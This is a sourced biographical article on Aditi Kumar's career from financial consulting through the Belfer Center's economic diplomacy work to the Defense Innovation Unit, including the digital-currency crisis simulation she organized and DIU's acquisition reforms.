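# Aditi Kumar: From Harvard's Belfer Center to the Defense Innovation Unit

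## Education and early career in finance and consulting, to 2018

Aditi Kumar is an American policy official who worked in financial consulting, ran a research center at Harvard and then went to the Pentagon, where she rose to principal deputy director of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the military. She was born in India, grew up in Missouri, and studied economics, business and public policy. Before 2018 she worked mainly on the rules for banks and markets that followed the 2008 financial crisis. She took her first defense post in March 2021, and by October 2023 she was a deputy director of DIU.

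The Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs, which Kumar ran from 2018 to 2021, is a research center at Harvard's public policy school, the Harvard Kennedy School. It works on international security and diplomacy, the environment and natural resources, and science and technology policy. According to the Belfer Center's *About Us*, it has more than 150 scholars in residence, including Harvard faculty, practitioners and a new international group of fellows each year.

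DIU exists because the Pentagon buys slowly. Defense Secretary Ash Carter launched it in August 2015, under the name DIUx, at a time when commercial technology was advancing faster than the military's own research. By the Defense Innovation Unit's own account it publishes open calls for solutions and awards prototype contracts within months, where the usual process takes years. It has changed a good deal since Kumar left. In January 2026 it became a "field activity", a status that gives it lasting authorities of its own, as the Defense Innovation Unit (2026) announced. By October 2026 its director, Owen West, had cut seven technology portfolios to three and gone on leave, with Travis Metz as acting director, according to Vincent (2026), in *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes ‘leave of absence’*. (The Pentagon also now calls itself the Department of War, after a 2025 executive order,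 though only Congress can change the name officially. In Kumar's years it was the Department of Defense.)

The Pentagon's Acquisition and Sustainment office, where Kumar was a senior advisor before DIU, has a much wider role. The Department of Defense's *Acquisition and Sustainment Leadership Transition* lists its under secretary's responsibilities as weapons buying, contracts, logistics, military installations, energy, chemical and biological defense and the defense industry. The section of federal law reproduced in PolicyRisk's *§133b Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment* also makes the under secretary the defense secretary's principal advisor on buying and upkeep.

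### Degrees

Kumar earned a Bachelor of Science in economics and a Bachelor of Arts in international studies at the University of Pennsylvania through the Huntsman Program, which combines business with international studies. She finished in 2010, according to ExecutiveBiz, a trade outlet that covers government contracting. *Aditi Kumar, Deputy Director of Defense Innovation Unit (DIU)*, a profile from the Potomac Officers Club, a membership club for the same industry, also lists political science studies at Sciences Po Lyon, in France, in 2008. She was at Penn then, so this was most likely a term or a year abroad.

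From 2015 to 2018 she was a dual-degree student at Harvard, studying for an MBA at the business school and a master's in public policy at the Kennedy School. She was also a "David M. Rubenstein and George Fellow" at Harvard, according to the Belfer Center press release on her appointment.

Kumar's policy degree is a master's in public policy, as reported in Carter (2018), *Aditi Kumar Named Belfer Center Executive Director*, a newsletter version of the announcement. The same degree appears in four biographies, each titled *Aditi Kumar*, from institutions where she has held posts since leaving government: the Belfer Center; CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University; Perry World House, a global affairs center at Penn; and The Asia Group, an advisory firm. These four share much of their wording and probably go back to one text, so they count for less than four separate confirmations,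 but Carter's account predates them. ExecutiveBiz and the Potomac Officers Club's profile incorrectly list the degree as a master's in "International Relations", though the club's own speaker biography, also titled *Aditi Kumar*, has it right.

A smaller discrepancy is that the club's profile lists "Finance" where every other source lists economics. This may not be an error, since finance could have been her concentration within the economics degree.

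### Student jobs

Her earliest listed job was as a consultant at the Small Business Development Center of the Wharton School, Penn's business school. She started in December 2007, while she was an undergraduate, and stayed until May 2010.

In 2009 she was also an analyst at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of the US central bank. This was probably a summer or part-time position, since the Potomac Officers Club's profile lists only the year and she had not yet finished her degree. ExecutiveBiz describes the work vaguely, as exposure to "various facets of financial services and public policies", but this indicates that Kumar had worked on finance from the government's side before she graduated.

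### Oliver Wyman

She worked at Oliver Wyman, a management consultancy, from September 2010 to June 2015, first as a consultant and then, from June 2013, as an engagement manager. She was in its financial services and public policy practices. According to Carter, the firm's public policy work in the United States dealt mainly with post-crisis capital-markets regulation, the rules on how banks and investors issue and trade shares, bonds and other securities.

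Congress had passed the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American law to come out of the financial crisis, in July 2010, two months before Kumar arrived. The act left much of the detail to regulators, who spent years writing it. Consultancies could sell advice to banks, which needed to know what the new rules would require of them, and to regulators, which needed to know how the rules would work in practice. Kumar's speaker biography at the Potomac Officers Club lists commercial banks, investment banks, US regulators and policymakers as her clients, and describes the work as "designing and implementing financial regulation".

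Her seniority in this work is less clear. Carter, her new employer, said in praising her that she "helped lead much of the firm's public policy work in the U.S." She held lower and middle ranks for nearly all of her time at the firm, so she probably helped with that work more than she led it.

### The World Economic Forum project

From May 2013 to May 2014, Kumar was a project manager at the World Economic Forum, where she ran discussions among an international committee of financial-sector chief executives, policymakers and academics. Carter described the topic as "socially responsible financial innovation". According to the speaker biography, the group discussed how to manage financial risk and design global financial regulation.

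The Potomac Officers Club's profile connects her with an initiative called *The Role of Financial Services in Society*. According to ExecutiveBiz, she became an engagement manager at Oliver Wyman in June 2013, a month after starting at the Forum, and held both jobs for most of a year. Oliver Wyman's *The Role of Financial Services in Society* explains that the firm and the Forum ran the initiative together, so the firm most likely lent her to the Forum and promoted her while she was there.

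The initiative responded to the loss of public trust in banks after 2008 and the scandals that followed. Its first public product was a "Multistakeholder Compact", a statement of commitments by the heads of large financial institutions, policymakers, academics and civil society groups. The Compact named nine needs of society that the financial system should put first. An August 2013 article by the World Economic Forum (2013) illustrates what its backers had in mind: households saving for a home or an education, businesses raising capital, and governments funding pensions.

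The club's profile describes Kumar as the head of the initiative, which seems to overstate her role. By August 2013 the participants had been meeting for about a year, and she had been at the Forum for three months. She may well have managed the project day to day from then on, but she did not start it and could have had only a short time to influence the Compact. All the other accounts give her title as "project manager", which fits the dates better.

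### The Treasury and the return to consulting

Kumar left Oliver Wyman for Harvard in 2015. From May to August 2016 she was a summer analyst at the US Treasury, a post that ExecutiveBiz describes as an internship. When Carter later spoke of her "public service at the Federal Reserve and U.S. Treasury", he was referring to this post and her 2009 job in New York. She held both jobs during her student years. They introduced her to two institutions important in financial regulation, but she had not yet held a long-term government job.

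She returned to Oliver Wyman in 2018 as a principal, a senior rank. Her later biographies mention only this title, and several place it "prior to her time at Harvard". That phrase must refer to her job at the Belfer Center, not to graduate school, because according to trade-press dates she became a principal in the year she finished her degrees. She held the rank for about ten months at most, after almost five years in lower ranks.

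During these years, Kumar also founded a non-profit to involve people in local politics, which Carter mentioned but did not name. She also researched and gave talks on financial regulation, macroeconomic policy, financial technology and blockchain, the shared digital ledger that underlies cryptocurrencies. Carter said he expected her to run the Center and add to its research.

### The whole career, with dates

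Nearly all the dates that include a month come from ExecutiveBiz. The Potomac Officers Club's profile gives the same years, but this is weak support because both pages advertise the same January 2024 conference, where Kumar was due to speak, and both use the same wrong name for her policy degree. The official biographies mostly leave out dates, but they confirm the titles of her main posts and the order in which she held them.

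The month she started at DIU is the best-supported month in her career timeline. Mitchell wrote in *Aditi Kumar*, an awards notice on the news site DefenseScoop, that she had taken the job "last October", which fits October 2023. Bennet's article on her appointment, *DIU Adds Aditi Kumar, Kirstin Riesbeck as Deputy Directors* (2024), is dated July 2, 2024, but it must have first come out earlier, because the pages for the January 2024 conference already list her in the post and the article's web address contains the date October 2023. The site seems to have redated an old story.

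| Dates | Post or degree | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2010 | BS in economics and BA in international studies, University of Pennsylvania | Potomac Officers Club (years); Carter (degrees) |
| December 2007–May 2010 | Consultant, Wharton Small Business Development Center | ExecutiveBiz |
| 2009 | Analyst, Federal Reserve Bank of New York | Potomac Officers Club |
| September 2010–May 2013 | Consultant, Oliver Wyman | ExecutiveBiz |
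| May 2013–May 2014 | Project manager, World Economic Forum | ExecutiveBiz |
| June 2013–June 2015 | Engagement manager, Oliver Wyman | ExecutiveBiz |
| 2015–2018 | MBA and master's in public policy, Harvard | Potomac Officers Club (years); Carter (degrees) |
| May–August 2016 | Summer analyst, US Treasury | ExecutiveBiz |
| 2018 | Principal, Oliver Wyman | ExecutiveBiz |
| November 2018–February 2021 | Executive director, Belfer Center | ExecutiveBiz |
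| March–December 2021 | Senior advisor for industrial policy, Department of Defense | ExecutiveBiz (dates); Belfer Center (title) |
| January 2022–September 2023 | Senior advisor to the under secretary for A&S | ExecutiveBiz (dates); Belfer Center (title) |
| From October 2023 | Deputy director for strategy, policy and national security partnerships, DIU | ExecutiveBiz; Mitchell |
| Later in the Biden administration | Principal deputy director, DIU | Belfer Center |
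| 2025–2026 academic year | Distinguished visiting fellow, Perry World House | Perry World House |
| After DIU, undated | Senior fellow, Belfer Center | Belfer Center |
| After DIU, undated | Non-resident research fellow, CSET | CSET |
| After DIU, undated | Senior advisor, The Asia Group | The Asia Group |

ExecutiveBiz also credits Kumar with "over two decades of industry experience", but the dates it gives rule this out. In January 2024 she was a little over 13 years into her career after college, or 16 years counting from her student consulting job in 2007.

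The month she took over at the Belfer Center is less certain. The recommended citation on the Center's newsletter article gives both "Fall/Winter 2018-2019" and "Summer 2018", while the undated press release gives her start only as "later this month". The later date has better support. Carter (2018) also refers to Kumar as the new executive director in *From the Director*, his column for the Fall/Winter issue, and the November start given by ExecutiveBiz fits that issue well. "Summer 2018" may be left over from an earlier issue's citation. If it is the date of the announcement, she started in the summer and November is a few months too late. Either way, she was in the job before the end of 2018.

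## Executive director of the Belfer Center, 2018–2021

Kumar's new boss was Ash Carter, the former defense secretary who had launched DIU. Carter took over the Belfer Center in 2017 and brought in Eric Rosenbach, his former chief of staff at the Pentagon, as co-director. By mid-2020 Kumar had published two articles with Rosenbach and written a crisis exercise in which both men performed.

### Appointment and duties

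In his announcement, issued as a Belfer Center press release, Carter credited Kumar with a "rare blend of skills" as an administrator and a thinker. He cited her record of managing complex projects and teams, and her scholarship on international affairs and economic policy. Her management record was easier to back up than her scholarship, as she had spent most of her working life in consulting.

Carter also already knew Kumar, who had just finished her degrees at Harvard. He ranked her among the most impressive graduates he and Rosenbach had met. Nicholas Burns, a former diplomat who taught at the Kennedy School, told him that she was "supremely smart, organized, responsible". Employers normally praise the people they hire, but these connections probably help explain how a specialist in bank regulation came to run a security research center. Kumar said she looked forward to working with the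 "professors and mentors" from her student days.

The three top jobs overlapped. Carter led the Center's programs and held a professorship in technology and global affairs, according to the Belfer Center's announcement, *Former Secretary of Defense Ash Carter to Lead New Technology and Global Affairs Effort*. Rosenbach taught public policy and started a bipartisan project to protect elections from cyberattacks, according to the Center's newsletter. When the Belfer Center named Kumar's successor, it described the executive director's job as working closely with Carter and Rosenbach "in running the Center". Rosenbach had been executive director himself from 2007 to 2010, according to Carnicelli Literary Management's *Eric Rosenbach*. Kumar also sat on the Center's board of directors.

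According to Carter's annual report for 2020, on the Belfer Center website, the Center went remote that year because of the pandemic and took in more than 240 research fellows, its largest class until then. After the killing of George Floyd, it asked every team to set priorities for diversity and inclusion. Carter wrote that he, Rosenbach and Kumar were collecting ideas on this from faculty, fellows, staff and students.

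Kumar's immediate predecessor is uncertain. Gary Samore, a former White House arms control official, succeeded Brigadier General Kevin Ryan as executive director in 2013, Fandos and Weinstock reported in the *Harvard Crimson*, the student newspaper. A Tufts University events page from March 2018 listed Samore as the Center's "Executive Director for Research". He may have been Kumar's immediate predecessor, or the Center may have split the post in two by then.

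### The Economic Diplomacy Initiative

Kumar also led the Economic Diplomacy Initiative, the Center's program on how economic policy and international affairs affect each other. The Center launched it in spring 2019 with the Mossavar-Rahmani Center for Business and Government, also at the Kennedy School, according to the Belfer Center's *Center Expands Focus on Economic Diplomacy and Its Global Impacts*. Burns and Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary and Harvard president, were its faculty co-chairs. Some form of the initiative may have existed before 2019, since Carter later called it "renewed" and it built on earlier talks by guests such as Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank.

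The program covered three subjects: who would write the rules of the world economy as power moved from the United States to a larger group of countries; how governments should use trade, investment, sanctions and aid for political ends; and how a government could help its own industries compete in critical sectors. The Belfer Center listed energy, finance, telecommunications and artificial intelligence among these sectors in a press release. The third subject was close to the industrial policy Kumar took up at the Pentagon in 2021.

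Students did much of the research and planned events. The Belfer Center's *U.S.-China Bipolar Rivalry in the Digital Age* describes a seminar series the initiative ran in fall 2020 on economic rivalry between the United States and China. Kumar hosted Yan Xuetong, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, who argued that the two countries were competing more for digital superiority than over ideology, and that most other countries would hedge between them. Other guests included TikTok's chief information security officer, Roland Cloutier, and the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. Farrell and Newman spoke on "weaponized interdependence", their term for how states that control the hubs of a global network, such as the payments system, can use it to coerce others. Kumar concluded that American security would depend on leadership in setting standards for the digital economy.

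The initiative has since ended. The Belfer Center's *Economic Diplomacy Initiative* page describes it in the past tense and says only that it ran through the Covid-19 pandemic.

### The dark web article

Kumar's first article with Rosenbach, *The Truth About the Dark Web* (Kumar and Rosenbach, 2019), appeared in F&D, the magazine of the International Monetary Fund. It covered illegal payments and the hidden websites that people reach through Tor, a free browser that conceals who and where they are. Kumar and Rosenbach defended the technology's legitimate uses, noting that dissidents rely on it to get around censorship and newspapers use it to hear from anonymous sources. They cited a study of 400 randomly chosen sites in which more than half were legal. Of the illegal ones, more than three quarters appeared to be marketplaces, with drugs the most popular goods.

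Bitcoin transactions on the dark web grew from about $250 million in 2012 to $872 million in 2018, but they made up less than 1% of all Bitcoin activity. Kumar and Rosenbach still wanted governments to act because of the harm the trade caused. They recommended that police forces and banks share more information across borders, that police improve their technical skills, and that regulators prepare to hold cryptocurrency firms to standards like those for banks. They cited new international guidance that such firms should identify both the sender and the receiver of a transfer.

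One weakness of the article is that it calls cryptocurrency "untraceable" while relying on Chainalysis, a firm that traces it. Bitcoin transactions are public, though the names behind them are not. Two months later, Kumar staged a scenario with a different version of the problem, in which a government could see every payment but would not share that information with Washington.

### "Digital Currency Wars"

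On November 19, 2019, the initiative staged a mock meeting of the National Security Council, the president's main forum for security decisions, before a full house at the Kennedy School. The Belfer Center's January 2020 recap, *Digital Currency Wars*, gives the date as November 16 in one passage. The 19th is right, because the Harvard Gazette's *Cryptocurrency and national insecurity* places the event on a Tuesday night, and the 16th was a Saturday. The other date may come from the players' briefing, which they received 72 hours in advance.

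The exercise was about central bank digital currency, money that a country's central bank issues in digital form. Like cash, it is a debt of the central bank. It differs from a bank balance, which is also digital but is a debt that a private bank owes to the customer, and from bitcoin, which no central authority manages or guarantees.

In the briefing memorandum's scenario, set in November 2021, China had launched a digital yuan in March 2020, and it already accounted for 95% of payments inside the country. Contractors on Chinese infrastructure projects abroad and shoppers in Indonesia, Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos were also using it, and Taiwan was considering it. Police in Beijing had arrested people who bought books at a shop that stocked banned political titles, which raised fears that the currency was a tool of surveillance.

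North Korea then tested a long-range missile, which flew 2,100 miles over southern Japan with a simulated warhead that survived re-entry. The country had paid for arms, rocket fuel and nuclear materials in digital yuan. The payments ran on Chinese-owned systems, so China could see them but American and European authorities could not. The Wall Street Journal's *Brace for the Digital-Money Wars* pointed out that Beijing would have been tacitly allowing the payments.

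Eight of the ten players had held senior government posts. The exceptions were Kumar and Neha Narula, a technologist from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The backgrounds below come from the recap and from the Belfer Center's *Digital Currency Wars Simulation Tests New Economic Challenges*.

| Role | Player | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Vice president | Meghan O'Sullivan | Former deputy national security advisor for Iraq and Afghanistan |
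| Treasury secretary | Lawrence Summers | Former Treasury secretary |
| Secretary of state | Nicholas Burns | Former under secretary of state |
| Defense secretary | Ash Carter | Former defense secretary |
| National security advisor | Eric Rosenbach | Former chief of staff to the defense secretary |
| Deputy national security advisor | Aditi Kumar | Executive director, Belfer Center |
| Director of national intelligence | Jennifer Fowler | Former Treasury official for terrorist financing |
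| Ambassador to China | Richard Verma | Former ambassador to India |
| Economic policy assistant | Gary Gensler | Former chairman of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission |
| Digital currency assistant | Neha Narula | Director of MIT's Digital Currency Initiative |

The Wall Street Journal called Kumar the "playwright" of the exercise. Carter wrote in his 2019 annual report that she organized it and that students helped design the crisis. She most likely led the writing of the scenario rather than the speeches, since students prepared the players' research and talking points and the players then argued among themselves.

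She opened on stage by summarizing intelligence that North Korea would be able to hit the continental United States with a nuclear warhead in six to nine months. According to the Harvard Gazette, she said the CIA believed this with a "high" degree of confidence, although the level in the memorandum was "medium". Later she explained that China's system could spread if other countries set up copies of it with their own banks and currencies. For example, Russia's central bank and largest commercial banks could join as nodes and issue a digital ruble.

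#### The debate

The council spent little time on military force, because the United States already had plans for a North Korean provocation. Burns wanted to condemn the launch and have Japan, South Korea, Australia and the European Union put pressure on North Korea. Summers put more weight on a deal with China because he thought sanctions on North Korea could not work without Chinese help. He added that this had largely been true "before the digital yuan". This was a strong objection to the scenario, because it implied that the digital yuan had mainly worsened an existing problem.

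The players then turned to SWIFT, the messaging network banks use to arrange cross-border payments. It matters for sanctions because Washington can use it to monitor payments and cut countries off. Gensler expected the dollar to keep its place in international commerce but thought SWIFT would stop being useful as a security tool. O'Sullivan thought the United States might lose its financial dominance. To raise the pressure, the organizers announced mid-meeting that hackers, apparently North Korean, had stolen $3 billion through SWIFT from banks in Germany, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The scenario had a real precedent in the theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank.

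Participants disagreed more sharply over whether the United States should have its own digital currency. Fowler was in favor, and Verma said the country was about to miss a revolution in financial technology and should "get on board". Others thought American payments were already digital enough that the benefits would be small. Accounts of Summers's position differ. According to the recap, he argued that the government could build a system "in-house", while the Harvard Gazette reports that he called for a public-private partnership.

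#### What the council recommended

The council gave the president three recommendations:

- **Explore an American digital currency.** The players agreed to study one, but the recap concedes that they did not agree on whether the country needed it.
- **Strengthen SWIFT.** They wanted better protection from hackers and more reasons for banks to stay. Summers suggested fewer secondary sanctions, which penalize foreign companies for dealing with a sanctioned country, because overuse was driving even friendly governments to look for alternatives.
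- **Reinforce alliances.** They proposed a joint delegation with South Korea, Japan, Australia and the European Union. Burns also wanted nearly four times as much money for the BUILD Act, a 2018 law that expanded American development finance.

They also wanted the president to call Xi Jinping at once. The recap's lessons put cooperation with China, including sharing data on suspicious payments, at the center of most economic policy. The recap also said that policymakers knew little about digital currencies beyond bitcoin and that technologists had not thought through the geopolitics. The press coverage partly supported the first point, since both the Harvard Gazette and the Wall Street Journal described the fictional digital yuan as a kind of cryptocurrency.

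The exercise is better evidence of how former officials would argue in such a crisis than of how likely the crisis was. The memorandum's most doubtful points were assumptions, above all that foreigners would adopt the digital yuan quickly and that China would let North Korea use it. Kumar worried more about preparation than about any one remedy. She asked in the Wall Street Journal whether the West was ready "not just technically, but legally", and whether it could protect privacy.

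### The *Foreign Affairs* article and the case against it

In 2020 she and Rosenbach also made the argument in *Foreign Affairs*. *Could China's Digital Currency Unseat the Dollar?* moved the scenario to Iran in 2022. In the scenario, Israeli intelligence has told Washington that Iran is buying parts for nuclear weapons and missiles. American sanctions are still in force, but Iran now does much of its foreign trade in a Chinese digital currency.

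The argument depends on the role of banks in enforcing sanctions. When a company pays a foreign supplier in dollars, the payment normally passes through banks that the United States regulates or can threaten. Those banks must refuse payments for a sanctioned country, and investigators can use their records to trace payments. If the buyer and seller use digital yuan instead, a Chinese system can settle the payment without an American bank or SWIFT. The US government then can't block the payment and may never learn of it.

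This claim is narrower than the one in the article's title, because a country can escape some sanctions without the dollar losing its rank. Kumar's program drew this distinction in the Belfer Center's *National Digital Currencies* (2020), an explainer produced with the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. According to the explainer, few experts expected the dollar to lose its dominant status, but rival currencies and payment systems could still weaken sanctions.

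Most of the counter-arguments concern the dollar's rank. In *The Future of the Dollar*, published in the same magazine on May 19, 2020, former Treasury secretary Henry Paulson (2020) dismissed the idea that Chinese financial technology would soon endanger the dollar as "not a serious concern". The economist Eswar Prasad explained why in an interview with Gordon (2021), *China's digital yuan is not going to displace the U.S. dollar*. Governments and investors hold reserves in a currency when the country behind it has a large economy, markets where they can buy and sell easily, an independent central bank, the rule of law and checks on political power. China had a large economy but, in Prasad's view, was not moving toward the institutions. He also said a digital yuan would change little because nearly all cross-border payments were already digital. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) likewise tied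 the currency's prospects abroad to trust in China's institutions and to looser capital controls, the limits on moving money in and out of the country.

These objections are strong against the claim that the yuan could replace the dollar, because a reserve currency needs the confidence of investors around the world. They are weaker against the claim about sanctions, because a weapons program needs only a few willing suppliers. They still have some force there, since Iran would have to spend the digital yuan it earned from oil, and suppliers outside China will hesitate to accept money they cannot freely convert.

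In a debate at Harvard Law School in October 2022, Daleep Singh made a case close to Kumar's. He had left the Biden White House that June after serving as a deputy national security adviser, the role she had played on stage. Singh granted that the dollar's share of world reserves was almost 20 times the yuan's, and that China and Russia could already pay each other without dollars. China's payment network was still small, though, with about 1,300 members, and it relied on SWIFT for payments abroad. He worried that digital currencies could let countries make non-dollar payments faster, in larger amounts and with less risk of detection. He wanted the United States to build a prototype so that it could help write the international rules, without committing to issue a digital currency.

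China's rollout was much slower than in Kumar's scenario. Trials began in spring 2020, and in July 2021 Gordon reported the central bank's claim that 10 million users had signed up. According to Prasad, the bank did not then plan to make the currency available for payments abroad in the short term. By October 2022, Singh said, the pilot had covered ten regions and the Winter Olympics, and hundreds of millions of wallets were reportedly in use. China was also testing cross-border payments with Hong Kong, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates.

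### Departure

Kumar left the Center in February 2021 to work at the Pentagon. The Belfer Center's *Center Alumni Tapped to Serve the Nation* (2021) counts more than a dozen members of the Center's community who joined the Biden administration, and lists her in a younger group of recent Kennedy School graduates.

The Center chose Natalie Colbert to replace Kumar. Colbert, also a Kennedy School graduate, had spent 13 years at the CIA as an analyst and manager. She started in July 2021, more than four months after Kumar left, the Belfer Center (2022) reported. Carter remained director until his death in October 2022. According to the Belfer Center, he and Rosenbach were succeeded by O'Sullivan, who had played the vice president in Kumar's exercise. Kumar later returned to the Center as a senior fellow.

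## Pentagon industrial policy and the move to the Defense Innovation Unit, 2021–2025

Kumar joined the Pentagon in March 2021 as a senior advisor in the Office of Industrial Policy, the part of Acquisition and Sustainment (A&S) that deals with the companies and supply chains the military depends on. In January 2022 she became senior advisor to the under secretary who runs A&S. She stayed until September 2023, according to ExecutiveBiz.

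William LaPlante was the under secretary for most of that time, taking office in April 2022. Acting officials ran A&S before him, including throughout Kumar's time in industrial policy. President Biden had first chosen Michael Brown, then the director of DIU, for the job. Brown withdrew in 2021 while the Pentagon's inspector general was investigating allegations about hiring at the unit. The inspector general later found them unsubstantiated.

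### Work at A&S

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a month after Kumar started advising the under secretary. The United States sent Ukraine missiles and shells from its own stocks, so A&S needed manufacturers to make more, both for Ukraine and to refill the American stockpile. Kumar's biographies list this work along with supply chains, military bases and housing, and the use of the Defense Production Act. The 1950 law lets the government have its orders filled before a company's other orders and help pay for new production capacity.

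Kumar's biographies differ on how large a role she played in this work. According to the speaker biography that the Potomac Officers Club published while she was in government, she "supported" these initiatives. Biographies from after she left give her a larger role. The Belfer Center credits her with leading the efforts on munitions, supply chains and the Defense Production Act, and Perry World House and CSET credit her with leading work on industrial production.

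Kumar probably supported the Pentagon's munitions work rather than led it. Advisors don't normally control budgets or sign contracts, and LaPlante, the officials under him and the armed services made the big decisions on munitions. She may well have run particular projects for him, but none of the biographies names one.

Some of A&S's work in these fields has no documented link to Kumar. For example, DIU's director told Congress that A&S's industrial base staff worked with DIU on batteries (Beck (2024), in *Outpacing China*). The military's battery orders were too small and their specifications too intricate to interest the big suppliers to carmakers, so the two offices were trying to standardize what it bought. Kumar was working at DIU by the time of that testimony. Mitchell wrote that Kumar's A&S job "greatly informs her work with DIU".

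### Appointment to DIU

DIU announced the appointments of Kumar and Kirstin Riesbeck in October 2023. According to Bennet, Kumar became deputy director for strategy, policy and national security partnerships, and Riesbeck deputy director for people, finance and management. Both belonged to the Senior Executive Service, whose civilian managers rank just below the president's top appointees.

Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin had approved the two posts as part of a larger increase in DIU's staff. He based them in the Pentagon, according to DefenseScoop's *With new hires and a fresh vision, the Pentagon unveils DIU 3.0* (2024), although DIU is headquartered in Mountain View, California. The location suited Kumar's job, which was to lead the teams for policy, legislative affairs, international affairs and partnerships with other government agencies, and to handle DIU's dealings with the armed services,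 the Joint Staff and the defense secretary's office.

Riesbeck ran operations, which covered hiring, budgets, the project portfolio and the staff who award contracts. She came from the Pentagon comptroller's office, where she was responsible for a professional community of about 54,000 finance staff, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *Kirstin Riesbeck*.

Their new boss, Doug Beck, had spent 13 years at Apple and was a captain in the Navy Reserve. He said their experience of "driving innovation at scale on a Department-wide level" would be central to his plans for DIU. He also spoke of the need for people fluent in both commercial technology and national security. That description fit the two of them less well, since neither had worked for a technology company, but they knew how the federal government worked. DIU already had plenty of people from industry but had been poorly placed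 to deal with obstacles in the rest of the department.

### How DIU buys technology

DIU's purchases begin when part of the military brings it a problem. Its staff check that companies already sell something relevant, then publish a broad statement of the problem instead of a detailed specification. Companies have about ten days to answer, usually in no more than five pages or 15 slides. DIU and its military partner hear pitches from the most promising, ask some of them for full proposals and negotiate agreements, all within another 60 to 90 days. The winners then have one to two years to build and test a prototype. DIU received 132 proposals for one project, a sort of internet in space, and had signed nine agreements by late 2023.

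These details come from *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal spending for Congress. The contracts are "other transaction" agreements, which are generally exempt from federal procurement regulations and the oversight that goes with them. Companies new to defense work can therefore avoid some costly requirements, such as setting up special accounting systems. If companies competed for the prototype agreement, the military can also buy the finished product from the winner without another competition.

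DIU signed 450 prototype agreements between fiscal years 2016 and 2023, worth about $1.7 billion. Its partners, mostly in the military, put up more than 90% of the money. DIU reports that 62 of the agreements led to production contracts, a success rate of 51% among projects with at least one finished prototype. The rate doesn't measure how much the military bought or how long it took to buy it. The Navy, for instance, had two finished prototypes of a small underwater drone in 2019 and awarded a production contract for one of them in 2023.

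Beck (2024) acknowledged in *DIU 3.0*, his public strategy for the unit, that DIU's prototypes were "rarely adopted" on a scale that made a real difference to war plans.

### Reporting to the secretary, and DIU 3.0

Large purchases depended on the armed services, over which DIU had limited influence. Since 2018 its director had reported to the under secretary for research and engineering. In April 2023 Austin made DIU report directly to him, as it had under Carter in 2016, and Congress wrote the arrangement into law that December.

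The director also joined the Deputy's Innovation Steering Group, a committee of the department's most senior civilian and military leaders, and set its agenda. The Department of Defense reported that Kumar considered such forums "really important" because fielding a new capability involves training and upkeep as well as technology.

Beck called the new phase DIU 3.0. In his account, DIU 1.0 had built a bridge to technology companies and DIU 2.0 had proved that their products could solve military problems. DIU 3.0 was meant to get enough of those products into use to deter a major war or help win one. Kumar previewed the strategy at the Potomac Officers Club's conference on January 31, 2024, a week before Beck published it. According to GovCon Wire's *Inside DIU 3.0 & Pentagon's Replicator Initiative With Aditi Kumar*, she described three tenets: focusing on the military's most critical capability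 gaps, working with the department's "engines of scale", and turning its innovation offices into a "community of impact".

The focus on critical gaps was a change from DIU 2.0, which had taken on a broad range of problems, wherever it could find both a military customer and a company with a solution. To learn what mattered most, DIU now placed staff, or "embeds", with the combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations. Kumar said it had embeds in six of the seven geographic commands. At Indo-Pacific Command, one was chief technology officer of a new directorate created to speed up technology projects. Beck insisted in Federal News Network's *DoD's demand for trilingual leaders is 'off the charts'* that the embeds were full members of the commanders' teams, not liaison officers.

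Kunkel, who later became DIU's first active-duty military deputy, thought the embeds had often been too junior. He told DefenseScoop (2026) that they "weren't always at the rank that could play in some of the circles". He is a general and was explaining the value of his own post, which gave him some reason to take this view. He also called the embeds critical, and DIU has kept them.

The "engines of scale" are mainly the armed services, which have the budgets for large orders. Beck wrote that DIU would work on a project only if a service had agreed that it would want the result. This rule should leave fewer successful prototypes without a buyer, but it also lets a service block technology that competes with its existing programs. Kumar's example of such a partnership was Replicator, the Pentagon's effort to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems.

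The "community of impact" responded to the spread of innovation offices across the department, whose overlapping requests confused the companies they were trying to attract. DIU brought these offices together in a new group in December 2023, but the confusion persisted. In January 2026 the defense secretary was still complaining of a "maze of competing front doors", and the department's directory of innovation organizations now has 294 entries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Innovation Ecosystem* (2026).

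Kumar's tenets were the first three of eight "lines of effort" in Beck's paper. She left out cooperation with allies, although she ran the international affairs team. DIU was already holding joint technology challenges with its Indian counterpart and had begun similar ones with Britain and Australia.

In February 2025, GAO found that DIU had set no performance goals or metrics for DIU 3.0, so it could not tell whether it was making progress. Officials planned to set goals but gave no date. DIU agreed with GAO's recommendations. DIU 3.0 was Beck's plan and Riesbeck managed the project portfolio, but Kumar was the deputy for strategy, so she probably shared responsibility for the missing goals and metrics.

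### The case for flexible funding

The Pentagon plans its budgets long before it spends the money, and Congress approves that money for particular programs and kinds of spending. A company with a successful prototype can wait years for an order, and a start-up may run out of cash first. People in the field call the gap between prototype and order the "valley of death".

Congress gave DIU a way to shorten the wait. It raised the unit's funding from $185 million in fiscal year 2023 to $983 million in 2024, according to GAO, and put $589 million of that into a new budget line called DIU Fielding. DIU can use this line for development, testing and purchases, among other things, without having to find separate money for each stage. Chip Walter, a retired Navy captain, called it "the most flexible form of funding" in the department (Walter (2025), in *From bureaucracy to battle*).

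DIU's budget was still small by Pentagon standards. With total department spending above $800 billion, its share was closer to 0.1% than to the figure of just over 1% given in Nextgov/FCW's *Defense officials hopeful incoming administration keeps funding cutting-edge tech* (2024).

Kumar wanted other offices to have the same freedom, and said such funding structures "should be proliferated across more parts of the department", according to Defense Daily's *DIU's Kumar*. The article is undated but carries a photograph from March 8, 2024. She spoke on a Thursday, possibly at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, on December 12, 2024. At the January conference she had said that the Pentagon was not asking Congress for new legal authorities for Replicator, so she seems to have been more concerned with how the money was provided than with what the law allowed.

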